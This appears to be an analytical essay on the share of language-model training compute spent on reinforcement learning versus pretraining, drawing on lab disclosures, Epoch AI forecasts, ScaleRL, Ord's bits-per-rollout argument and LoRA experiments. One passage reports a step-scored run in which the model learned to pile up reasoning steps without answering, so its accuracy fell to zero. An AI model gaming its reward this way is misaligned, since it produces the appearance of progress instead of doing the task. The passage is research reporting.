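OpenAI has said that o3 used about ten times as much compute as o1, its first reasoning model, but not how much o1 used. Observers generally take the comparison to refer to RL compute. Kourabi and Patel report that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all started from the same base model, GPT-4o. If both are right, pretraining compute stayed the same from o1 to o3, and the ratio of RL to pretraining compute also rose tenfold. It could have gone from 1% to 10%, or from 10% to 100%.

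For years, each new GPT model took more compute to train than the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that the final training run of GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Until about September 2024, most language models had received about a hundred times as much pretraining as post-training. New reasoning methods then made extra compute more useful in post-training than in pretraining. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI scaled these methods up as far as it could on a smaller model. Doing the same with a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have needed more experiments and more time, and competitors were already ahead in coding.

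In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, a developer could spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, or get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on better post-training. Post-training's share of the spending rises from 1% to 9%, even though the developer spends no more on it. We therefore can't infer how much RL GPT-5 received by comparing it with GPT-4.5. If GPT-5's base model was small enough, RL could have used as much compute as pretraining, or more, and the total would still have been below GPT-4.5's.

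The comparison also covers only final training runs. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, because OpenAI's research computing budget was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Google seems to have scaled up RL more slowly. Kourabi and Patel estimate that post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro took less than 5% as much compute as pretraining when the model came out. They believe Google increased post-training compute for Gemini 3 but still used little compared with other leading laboratories. So even a closed model could compete at the frontier in 2025 without a high RL share.

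### What xAI claimed for Grok 4

A slide from xAI's Grok 4 launch in July 2025 suggested that the company had used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. It also showed equal pretraining compute for Grok 3 and Grok 4. The Information reported from the launch that Grok 4 had received ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3. Together, these figures imply that Grok 3's RL compute was about a tenth of its pretraining compute, so RL's share of the two combined rose from about 9% to 50% in one release.

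The slide did not make clear whether "compute" meant chip time or operations. The two can differ widely because RL performs fewer operations per hour of chip time than pretraining does, and xAI's prices give a crude measure of the gap. xAI charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Grok 4, which suggests that an output token takes about five times as much chip time as an input token. One outside estimate puts pretraining at about 3 × 10^26 operations. If RL used the same amount of chip time but performed a fifth as many operations per hour, it came to about 6 × 10^25 operations, or 17% of the combined total.

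That is probably too low, because RL also includes updating the weights, which can run about as efficiently as pretraining. Suppose xAI divided its RL chip time the way Xiaomi divided its RL spending, with 43.5% going to updates and the rest to writing and grading. If only writing and grading ran at a fifth of pretraining's utilisation, RL would have used about 55% as many operations as pretraining, making the RL share 35%. Xiaomi's updates seem to have run far less efficiently than pretraining, though, so xAI's RL share could be below 35%.

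xAI's timetable gives some reason to read the slide as chip time. An amount of pretraining like Grok 3's would have kept 100,000 H100s busy for about three months. At a fifth of the utilisation, matching it in operations would have taken the same chips fifteen months, or seven and a half months with 200,000 chips. Grok 4 came out five months after Grok 3. With efficient updates, however, RL would need less than twice the chip time of pretraining to match its operations, which xAI could have managed. The slide is therefore fair evidence of parity in chip time and weak evidence of parity in operations.

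### Epoch AI's forecast of May 2025

Two months before that slide, Epoch AI had forecast that RL would catch up with total training compute within about a year. RL compute appeared to be growing tenfold every three to five months, and tenfold every four months is a thousandfold a year. The compute used for the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year, so RL would gain on it by a factor of 200 a year and close a hundredfold gap in just over ten months. No laboratory could sustain that growth once RL made up a large part of its computing, and after catching up, RL compute could grow only as fast as the total.

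Epoch AI thinks a gap of that size was still usual in September 2024. Ten months from then is July 2025, when Grok 4 launched, so by that count the forecast looks good for xAI, at least in chip time. It was badly wrong for released weights. R1-Zero's RL was 3.75% of pretraining in January 2025, and tenfold growth every four months would have multiplied it more than 500 times by December. DeepSeek's stated minimum for V3.2 that month was only 2.7 times as high, and it covered all post-training. The 5% estimate for Qwen came a month later. MiMo-V2.6-Pro appeared sixteen months after the forecast, and its RL was still less than a quarter the size of its pretraining.

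Part of the problem was that the growth rate came largely from one company's increase between two models. A developer can quickly increase a small amount of RL compute tenfold, and xAI did so again between Grok 3 and Grok 4. By September 2025, Epoch AI was writing that such growth probably could not continue for much more than a year. That prediction was sounder than its earlier date for parity because it did not depend on how much RL any particular laboratory was doing.

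### Anthropic's disclosure about Claude

Evidence about total training compute came out on 4 December 2026. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the figure to an article by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer.

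A company could say this about pretraining and leave out a large RL run. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified on X that the figure includes RL and other post-training. This is a second-hand report of a social media post, but if it is right, RL for most of these models was also below 10^26 operations. If Grok 4's RL had used as many operations as its pretraining, the RL alone would have used about three times that limit. Even at the lowest estimate above, its RL would have used more than half of it.

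The disclosure still doesn't reveal Claude's RL share. It would fit a model with 9 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and 10^24 of RL, or one that divided the same total equally between the two. But it does show that RL for most Claude models has not grown to the size of the largest training runs of 2025, if outside estimates of those runs are right. In that sense Epoch AI's forecast failed for most Claude models, even if RL has caught up with their own, smaller pretraining runs.

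"Most" also leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, and probably Claude Opus 5.5 as well. Nesov had earlier guessed that the initial pretraining of the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations. He now thinks that several of them fall below 10^26 in total, which would make his earlier guess at least three times too high. Outsiders have good formulas for estimating pretraining, so their estimates of post-training for Gemini and Qwen deserve at least as much caution.

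Claude's total training compute may have grown less than Anthropic once expected. According to a statement that Willison (2025) posted in March 2025, the company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and that future models would be "much bigger".

Anthropic published other data with the figure, but they don't show how much compute RL used. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) charts the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any RL. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. Most of the improvement must therefore have come after pretraining. But one can't convert a ten-point gain on the index into chip-hours, especially when the methods were also improving.

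### What the missing figures could change

No model with released weights is documented as having used nearly as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Among closed models, the only evidence of such near-parity is for Grok 4, whose developer suggested it but did not define it. The other closed models in the table have either low outside estimates of RL's share or no share listed.

The missing figures matter less for MiMo-V2.6-Pro than for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3. Xiaomi's $2.62 million leaves out the specialist models and the final distillation, so RL's true share is higher than 8–18%. But for RL to match pretraining, Xiaomi would have had to spend another $9 million to $25 million on those stages, about four to ten times the cost of the main run, which seems unlikely. No similar estimate limits RL's share for DeepSeek-V4 or Kimi K3. V4's design requires many RL runs, and DeepSeek could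 have afforded to spend as much on RL as on pretraining, so any claim that RL was a small or large part of V4's training is a guess.

The published figures are also not a fair sample. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Xiaomi all drew attention for how little their training cost, and xAI was advertising how much RL it had done. A developer whose RL budget is neither notably small nor notably large has little reason to publish it.

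Some laboratories have started to report on their company-wide compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures, including how compute is allocated. A company-wide breakdown can show whether RL is growing, but it doesn't give RL's share for a particular model unless it also separates final runs from experiments. Developers would have to publish chip-hours for each stage of each model to show that share, as the Indian-language project did in a seven-line table.

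## What does extra RL compute buy, and will its share keep growing?

GPT-4o and o1, two models that OpenAI released in 2024, were almost equally good at predicting text before RL. But GPT-4o scores 127 on an index of general capability and o1 scores 142.5, so RL seems to have produced a large improvement. Whether a developer should keep shifting chips toward RL depends on how much the next tenfold increase in RL compute would improve the model, and how much the same chips could improve it in pretraining.

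### Pretraining loss and capability

Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts the next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens in a test text. A loss of 0.904 means that the correct token typically had a probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.876 means nearly 42%.

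In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), disclosed the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, reports that the figures cover 13 models and that the test text came from OpenAI's own code.

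The capability index combines many tests into one score, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each test has a difficulty, and each model has a capability. A model's expected score on a test follows an S-shaped curve, low when its capability is well below the test's difficulty and high when it is well above. A statistical fit finds the capabilities and difficulties that best match all the results, so two models can be compared even if they were run on different tests. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anthropic computes its own version from internal and external tests, as the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains.

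Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, which is about 15 months of progress at OpenAI's average pace from 2022 to 2025, and it scored 10 points higher on the index. o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o and o3 scored 22 points higher, with hardly any improvement in loss. The choice of tests makes some difference to the scores, but not enough to close these gaps. Epoch AI gives o1 almost the same score as Anthropic does, and gives o3 a score of 147, about two points lower than Anthropic's.

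The near-identical losses are expected if o1 and o3 started from GPT-4o's base model, as Kourabi and Patel report. They make it unlikely that better pretraining explains the gain, but they don't show that RL alone does. OpenAI also trained o1 on written examples of reasoning, according to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, and o1 spends more time reasoning before it answers.

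That extra time may account for most of the gain. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares Claude 3.6 Sonnet with 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, on a mathematics test. When both write the same amount, 3.7 does only slightly better. It does much better when it writes about 30 times as much, which RL taught it to do productively. This suggests that much of the benefit of RL comes from teaching models to turn more computing at the time of use into better answers.

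The comparison also can't show what GPT-4.5 would have scored with o3's RL, which might well have been more than 149. OpenAI hasn't published o1's RL compute, so we don't know how much compute the 15.5 points took.

### ScaleRL's curve and its ceiling

Khatri and colleagues did publish the compute, in October 2025. They called their preferred combination of methods ScaleRL and described its progress with a curve that rises and then flattens:

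pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute used so far and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its eventual gain. B sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point.

If B is 2, a run reaches 50% of its total possible gain at C_mid, 80% at twice that compute, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times. If B is 1, the corresponding figures are 50%, 67%, 80% and 91%. A developer near the ceiling can therefore pay for much more compute and get almost no further gain.

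To test the curve, Khatri and colleagues kept 1,000 mathematics problems out of training and had the model attempt each one 16 times every 100 training steps. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their longest run, leaving out the erratic early part, and results from the remaining 50,000 followed the curve closely. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a fit to the first 16,000 chip-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings within about two percentage points of one another.

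These forecasts are good over a factor of two or three in compute, but they don't show that anyone could forecast a tenfold increase. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve describes progress on a familiar kind of task. Khatri and colleagues found a similar trend on a separate mathematics exam, but they leave open how well the gains carry over to other tasks.

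Different methods had different ceilings, partly because of numerical errors. The generators and trainers run different software, which can give slightly different probabilities for the same token. RL updates depend on the ratio between those probabilities, so the errors distort what the model learns, and further training doesn't remove the distortion. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, the ceiling rose from 52% to 61%.

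The way a method caps updates also affects the performance ceiling. In DAPO, a common method, a token whose probability has already moved too far can drop out of the update. CISPO, which MiniMax introduced, limits the token's weight but keeps it in the update, and it reached a much higher ceiling. Larger batches and longer answers also raised the ceiling, although both slowed progress at first. A laboratory that compares methods only in short runs may therefore choose one that stops improving sooner.

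Most other choices, such as the order of the problems, changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling but had little effect on the ceiling itself. Even the important choices each mattered less when combined with the others. When Khatri and colleagues reversed ScaleRL's decisions one at a time, most versions reached similar ceilings, but less efficiently.

A ceiling also applies only to a given model and set of problems. Scout overtook the 8-billion-weight model's best result with a sixth of that model's RL compute. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a related limit in about 120,000 H200-hours of experiments on three models of 4 to 8 billion weights. As the RL budget grew, the best number of rollouts per problem rose and then levelled off. In one set of experiments, they tried as many as 2,048, but 512 remained the best choice. They argue that this levelling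 off is expected when the base model and the problems stay fixed.

New problems can raise the limit if they suit the model. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) measured whether a model could solve a task at least once in 128 attempts. By that measure, RL improved on the base model only when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. A better base model also helps. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), the models that did best before RL generally also did best after it. More RL compute is therefore worth most to a developer who also keeps improving the base model and finding harder tasks.

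### Dividing a budget between pretraining and RL

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied pretraining and post-training together. This would be far too expensive with leading language models, so they used chess, where small models can play reasonably well and a program can check every move.

Their models had between 5 million and 1 billion weights. In pretraining, the models learned to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess. They then learned from examples to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. In RL they solved chess puzzles, scoring 1 if every move was correct and 0 otherwise. Shen and colleagues ran RL on models of four sizes, starting from versions with different amounts of pretraining, for 36 combinations in all. From the results they derived a joint scaling law:

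pass rate = f(pretraining loss) + g × log₁₀(RL compute ÷ 10^20 FLOP)

The first term, f, is the pass rate the model should reach after 10^20 operations of RL, and it is higher for models with a lower pretraining loss. The factor g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It rises with the number of pretraining tokens and, more weakly, with model size. More pretraining therefore raises both the pass rate after a given amount of RL and the gain from adding more.

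The formula has no ceiling because most of the runs stopped before they flattened. Shen and colleagues treat it as a straight-line approximation to the middle of the curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted. The formula can't hold indefinitely because a pass rate can't exceed 100%. The measured gains shrank on easy puzzles that nearly all the stronger models could solve.

With little compute, the best results came from using nearly all of it for pretraining, because RL accomplished little with a weak model. As compute increased, further pretraining brought smaller gains, and the best RL share rose from 5% to 32% of operations for the model with 20 million weights. Shen and colleagues also used the formula to search for the best division across model sizes, and found that the RL share rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to 28% for one with 680 million.

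Those shares are in FLOP. RL's low utilisation makes the result worse, but it doesn't much change the best way to divide a fixed number of chip-hours, because the gain depends on the logarithm of RL compute. A developer following the formula would still give RL roughly 28% of its chip time. If RL ran at a fifth of pretraining's utilisation, that chip time would supply only about 7% of the total FLOP.

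These percentages may not hold for a leading model. The search covered budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 operations, whereas pretraining MiMo-V2.6-Pro took about 7.6 × 10^24, over 7,000 times the upper limit. The largest budgets in the search also exceeded those of the actual training runs. Shen and colleagues describe the link between pretraining and the speed of RL progress as a local trend that holds where the models still have room to improve.

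They also tested a language model with 1 billion weights on mathematics, comparing 14 versions pretrained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. More pretraining again led to better results after RL and faster improvement during it. This gives some support to the form of the law, but the finding that RL's share rises comes from the chess experiments.

The best split between pretraining and RL also depends on how many attempts the model gets. The shares above assume one attempt per puzzle. When the model had 16 attempts and needed only one to succeed, RL helped the larger models little and sometimes hurt, so more pretraining could be the better use of compute. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of moves the model already favored. On hard puzzles, it sometimes did the same for a correct move that the model had almost never chosen, but also for wrong moves. A developer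 who wants a dependable assistant therefore has more reason to spend compute on RL than one who plans to generate many answers and check them automatically.

### Ord's 10,000-fold estimate

RL also competes with inference, because a developer can often get better answers by letting a model write more. In November 2025 Ord estimated how the two compare, using two charts from OpenAI's launch of o1. The charts show how accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, changed as OpenAI increased either RL compute or the compute the model used to answer.

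In the two charts, about 100 times as much inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while about 100 times as much RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord reads the RL line as half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% takes four tenfold increases in RL compute (10,000 times as much), compared with two in inference compute.

The result is sensitive to small errors in reading the charts. Using the rounded percentages instead of Ord's judgment that the slope is half gives about 4,000. A later OpenAI chart, showing o1 and o3 improving from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, gives about 7,000. These figures support a ratio in the thousands, with 10,000 as a convenient round number.

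Ord checks the rule against how many tokens each model needs. o3, which used about ten times o1's RL compute, matches o1's results with about a third of the tokens, as expected under the rule. On two other tests, GPT-5 needs about a third as many tokens as o3. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-5's figure, so this comparison can't confirm the rule.

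RL looks even worse when compared with pretraining. Ord cites earlier estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, improves a model as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Matching that improvement with RL would then take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

Increasing RL nevertheless added little to total training compute while RL was small. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times pretraining, which is less than a tenth more, and gives the same gain as tripling the tokens in every answer. Once RL equals pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that by nearly ten. Ord therefore expected perhaps one or two more such increases before further RL growth required much more total compute.

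Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL's gains come largely through longer outputs but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. The slopes are based on only a few data points, the original charts have no numbers on the compute axis, and outsiders don't know the details that could affect the trends. RL methods have probably also improved since o1 and o3. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it was a tiny part of training costs, and developers have since built better and more varied tasks.

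For example, Epoch AI points to ScaleRL, whose curve climbs more than twice as steeply as that of GRPO, an older method. The comparison comes from much smaller runs than OpenAI's, but if the slope in Ord's estimate doubled, it would take only 100 times as much RL, instead of 10,000, to match 100 times as much inference.

The exchange rate also applies only to tasks that a model can already do by thinking longer. Epoch AI notes that RL has made possible some tasks that earlier models could not have done with any amount of inference, including many of the long software tasks that METR uses.

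The cost of longer answers may be temporary. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls about five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell to about a third over those eight months.

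These objections weaken Ord's exchange rate more than his argument about cost. A tenfold increase in RL costs far more when RL is half of training than when it is 1%, however much the increase improves performance. But the evidence for the size of that improvement comes mainly from two models, the newer from April 2025, and is too thin to establish a limit on RL today.

### What would push the RL share up or down

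Developers with a low RL share can still raise it cheaply. If Xiaomi had spent ten times as much on MiMo-V2.6-Pro's main RL run, or about $26 million, the combined cost of pretraining and RL would have risen by a factor of 1.8 to 2.6. RL's share of that cost would have risen from 8–18% to 48–69%. Judging by cost alone, many open-weight developers could still make an increase that xAI, if its slide was right, had already made by July 2025.

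Whether extra RL compute is worth the money depends on having suitable tasks. Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), so at least one leading laboratory has put great effort into supplying them. Better methods can also raise the best RL share of the budget if they make the curve of performance against RL compute steeper or raise its ceiling. Under the formula of Shen and colleagues, a method that only halves the compute needed for the same result would improve the model but leave the best division of the budget roughly unchanged.

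Safety rules could also favour RL. Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measures, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that developers would then have an incentive to get more out of RL instead. Kaplan would also track the capability of finished models. A limit on capability would not give developers this reason to shift compute from pretraining to RL.

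RL's share of training compute should level off once it is large, but it could level off much earlier for a developer who runs out of useful tasks or keeps the same base model until RL nears its ceiling. The chess results fit a gradual rise better than RL taking over most of training. The best RL share rose from about 20% to 28% as the model became almost 14 times larger, and the best models still needed more pretraining as budgets grew.

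Renewed growth in pretraining could reduce RL's share of compute. Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the company's loss has fallen from about 0.91 with GPT-4 to below 0.8, and Pachocki thinks another burst of fundamental advances in pretraining is possible as soon as 2027.

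But a faster fall in loss doesn't necessarily mean more pretraining compute. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training FLOP, and he expects some gains to come from choices such as how much code to include in the data. Because OpenAI's test text is code, training on more code could lower the published loss more than it lowers the loss on other text.

If better data and methods explain most of the fall, developers are getting stronger base models for the same compute. The RL share then needn't drop and might rise, since RL improves stronger models faster. If larger pretraining runs explain most of it, the share will fall unless RL grows as quickly. The share can fall even while the amount of RL compute per model grows. For example, a developer who spends 82 units on pretraining and 18 on RL, and then quadruples pretraining while doubling RL, cuts the RL share from 18%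 to about 10%.

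## How much of the RL effort stays in the weights?

Xiaomi's main RL run for MiMo-V2.6-Pro cost $2.62 million and trained on about 750,000 rollouts. If each rollout had been graded only pass or fail, all the results would fit in a 94-kilobyte file. Most of the compute went into the rollouts, which aren't in the released weights. The compute used for RL and the information it leaves in the weights can therefore differ by many orders of magnitude.

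### Bits per rollout

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) uses bits to compare pretraining with RL. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Identifying the next token in a text from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits of information if nothing else is known. Knowing how common each token is cuts this to about 11 bits. Context cuts it further, and Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits for most of pretraining. Every token gives the model this information because the model didn't write the text.

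In RL the model writes the text, so only the score tells it anything it couldn't have worked out from its own weights. For a pass-or-fail task with pass rate p, the average information is

bits per rollout = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a pass/fail result is highest, at 1 bit, when the model passes half the time. It falls to 0.81 bits at a pass rate of 25%, 0.08 bits at 1%, and zero at 0% or 100%.

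Ord's main example is a task that takes a million tokens to attempt. The rollout yields at most one bit of information, whereas a million tokens of pretraining text yield about three million bits. RL and pretraining use a similar number of operations per token, so the same amount of compute yields roughly a millionth as much information in RL. Ord guessed the million-token figure from the 16 million tokens of input and output that METR allowed o3 for each of its software tasks. Reasoning problems of o1's generation took about 10,000 tokens, so the gap for them is about 30,000-fold. For Xiaomi's rollouts, it would be 330,000-fold to 450,000-fold.

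The one-bit limit follows from how standard RL computes its updates, as Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) explains. Each update takes the change to the weights that would make a rollout more likely and multiplies it by the rollout's advantage. That change depends only on the current weights and the rollout, so the update can't contain more information about what the grader rewards than the advantage does. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million rollouts, which at one bit each gives at most about 5.3 million bits, or 660 kilobytes. At 100,000 chip-hours, that is 53 bits per chip-hour.

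A model may learn less than these limits allow. Ord checks the pretraining figure by dividing GPT-4's estimated storage, at roughly 30 bits per weight, by its training tokens, and gets about 3 bits per token. But Thinking Machines Lab cites experiments in which networks could store only about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, GPT-4 would have kept about 0.2 bits per token, and the gap for a million-token rollout would still be about 200,000-fold.

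### Richer feedback and the value of a bit

A grader can give more information than a pass or fail. Ord notes that a score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory provide 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Xiaomi's second grader ranks solutions that passed the tests, but even a complete ranking of 16 attempts contains about 44 bits, or less than 3 per attempt.

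Scoring each step or each token would raise the limit much further. Gernitis tested this in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (2026), a Stanford course report, by training a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights on mathematics problems. One version scored only the final answer, another scored each reasoning step, and a third scored each token by how likely a larger model would have been to write it. Before training, the model solved 37.5% of the test problems. With every weight trainable, final-answer scoring raised this to 55% and token-level scoring raised it to 42%. Step-level scoring raised it to 48%, but the model then learned to write more and more steps without giving an answer, and its accuracy fell to zero.

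Token-level scores supplied the most information, but that information was about how closely the model resembled its teacher, while the sparser score measured the same thing as the test. These were short runs with 100 test problems, so they don't show that detailed feedback is generally worse, but they illustrate Ord's caveat that a bit's value depends on what it is about. Knowing whether a program works is nearly always useful, while much of the information in pretraining text concerns details such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

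The one-bit limit also leaves out what a model can learn about its surroundings. An agent's rollout includes output that the model didn't write, from the programs it runs, and that output can affect the update along with the score. Thinking Machines Lab adds that one bit per rollout is not a fundamental limit of RL, since other algorithms that train a model to predict what it will observe could extract far more information.

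### How many weights RL changes

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models weight by weight before and after RL, and concluded that RL typically changes only 5–30% of the weights. Several of the models were trained with methods such as DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers and needs no new rollouts. In the four models that generated rollouts during training, between 14% (R1-Zero) and 32% of the weights changed. Training on written demonstrations, by contrast, changed 85–94%.

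RL seems to leave most weights unchanged mainly because it trains a model on text the model was already likely to write. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model on its own correct answers without RL, about 90% of the weights stayed the same. DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged.

The percentages depend on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001. With a tolerance a thousand times smaller, the share of unchanged weights fell from 81% to 52% in one Mistral model but hardly moved in DeepSeek's mathematics model. The files' 16-bit number format also hides small changes. A weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001, so rounding erases anything much smaller.

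Even a sparse change can involve many weights. R1-Zero has 671 billion, and 14% of them is 94 billion, far more than the 5.3 million bits its scores could have supplied. Much of the pattern of changes must therefore reflect which rollouts the model generated. In principle, someone with the base model, the exact software and its random seeds could rebuild R1-Zero from the short record of scores, but they would have to repeat every rollout and update, which would take a great deal of computation. The released weights are ready to run without that work.

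Mukherjee and colleagues also retrained two models, updating only the weights that had changed in the first run. The results were nearly identical to those of the first run, and one model scored 72.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 69.8% originally. But they needed the first run to identify those weights. Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance, so one run only partly predicts which weights the next will change.

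### RL with very few trainable numbers

Restricting what RL can change is a better test of how much it needs to store. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices for each weight matrix, adding their product to it. At rank 1, the smallest setting, Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million trainable parameters, equivalent to less than 0.04% of the model's size.

Thinking Machines Lab found that RL with rank-1 LoRA add-ons performed as well as RL that updated all the weights. This held for Llama on two sets of mathematics problems, and for an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model on a larger and harder set. One of the Llama runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so the scores supplied at most 320,000 bits, and the add-on had nearly ten times that many parameters. When the same laboratory trained models on large sets of demonstrations, small add-ons lacked the capacity to keep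 up with training all the weights. *Tina* applied LoRA to RL on a model with 1.5 billion weights, and matched or beat other RL models built on the same base at a tiny fraction of their computing cost.

In Gernitis's runs, a rank-1 add-on was enough for all three kinds of score. This complicates the explanation, because if the number of bits determined how large an add-on RL needs, token-level scores should have required a larger one. However, the runs had only 1,600 rollouts of at most 1,536 tokens, so even the most detailed scores may not have filled the smallest add-on.

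Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much smaller. Their method, TinyLoRA, builds the change to every matrix from fixed random patterns and trains only the strength of each pattern, which the whole model can share. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 13 such numbers, which take up 26 bytes:

| Trainable numbers | Average on six mathematics tests |
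|---|---|
| None | 40.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% |
| 196 | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% |

Training 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the gain from training every weight. RL was essential to this result. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the model reached 91% when the 13 numbers were trained with RL, but only 83% when the same 13 were trained on demonstrations.

The size of the gain is less certain than it appears in the table. Morris and colleagues took the top and bottom rows from an earlier study, and they give the untrained model's GSM8K score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary LoRA improved the Qwen2.5 Instruct model by only 2.9 points on the mathematics test MATH-500, while Morris and colleagues' table shows a 13.6-point gain on that test from full training. Differences in prompts, answer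 formats and length limits could explain much of this gap, so some of the improvement may not be better reasoning.

Kulkarni and colleagues also tried base models, which have more to gain. For Qwen2.5-7B, training 4 numbers with RL added 6.9 points on MATH-500, training 256 added 16.9, and training 81 million added 28.5. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B gained at most 1.9 points with up to 4 numbers. Qwen's developers are known to have included pretraining data that improves mathematical ability, so a small adjustment may be enough to bring out what the model had already learned. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and that only the style had to change, for example toward longer answers.

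Some evidence comes from outside mathematics. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) ran RL on a 4-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model with an ordinary LoRA add-on, then trained a TinyLoRA version to imitate the result and rounded each of its numbers to one of five values. The small version kept 84–97% of the accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, though it was on average 14,796 times more compressible. When they applied RL directly to the tiny add-on, the reward was about 10% lower. Finding the improvement evidently required more freedom to change the model than storing it did.

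### New abilities or more reliable ones

If RL only made a model more likely to do what it could already do, one would expect the change to be small. Researchers test this by giving models many attempts at each problem. A model that succeeds with probability p on one attempt succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). If RL raises that rate from 1% to 90%, the user gets a far better model, but pass@256 rises only from 92% to almost 100%.

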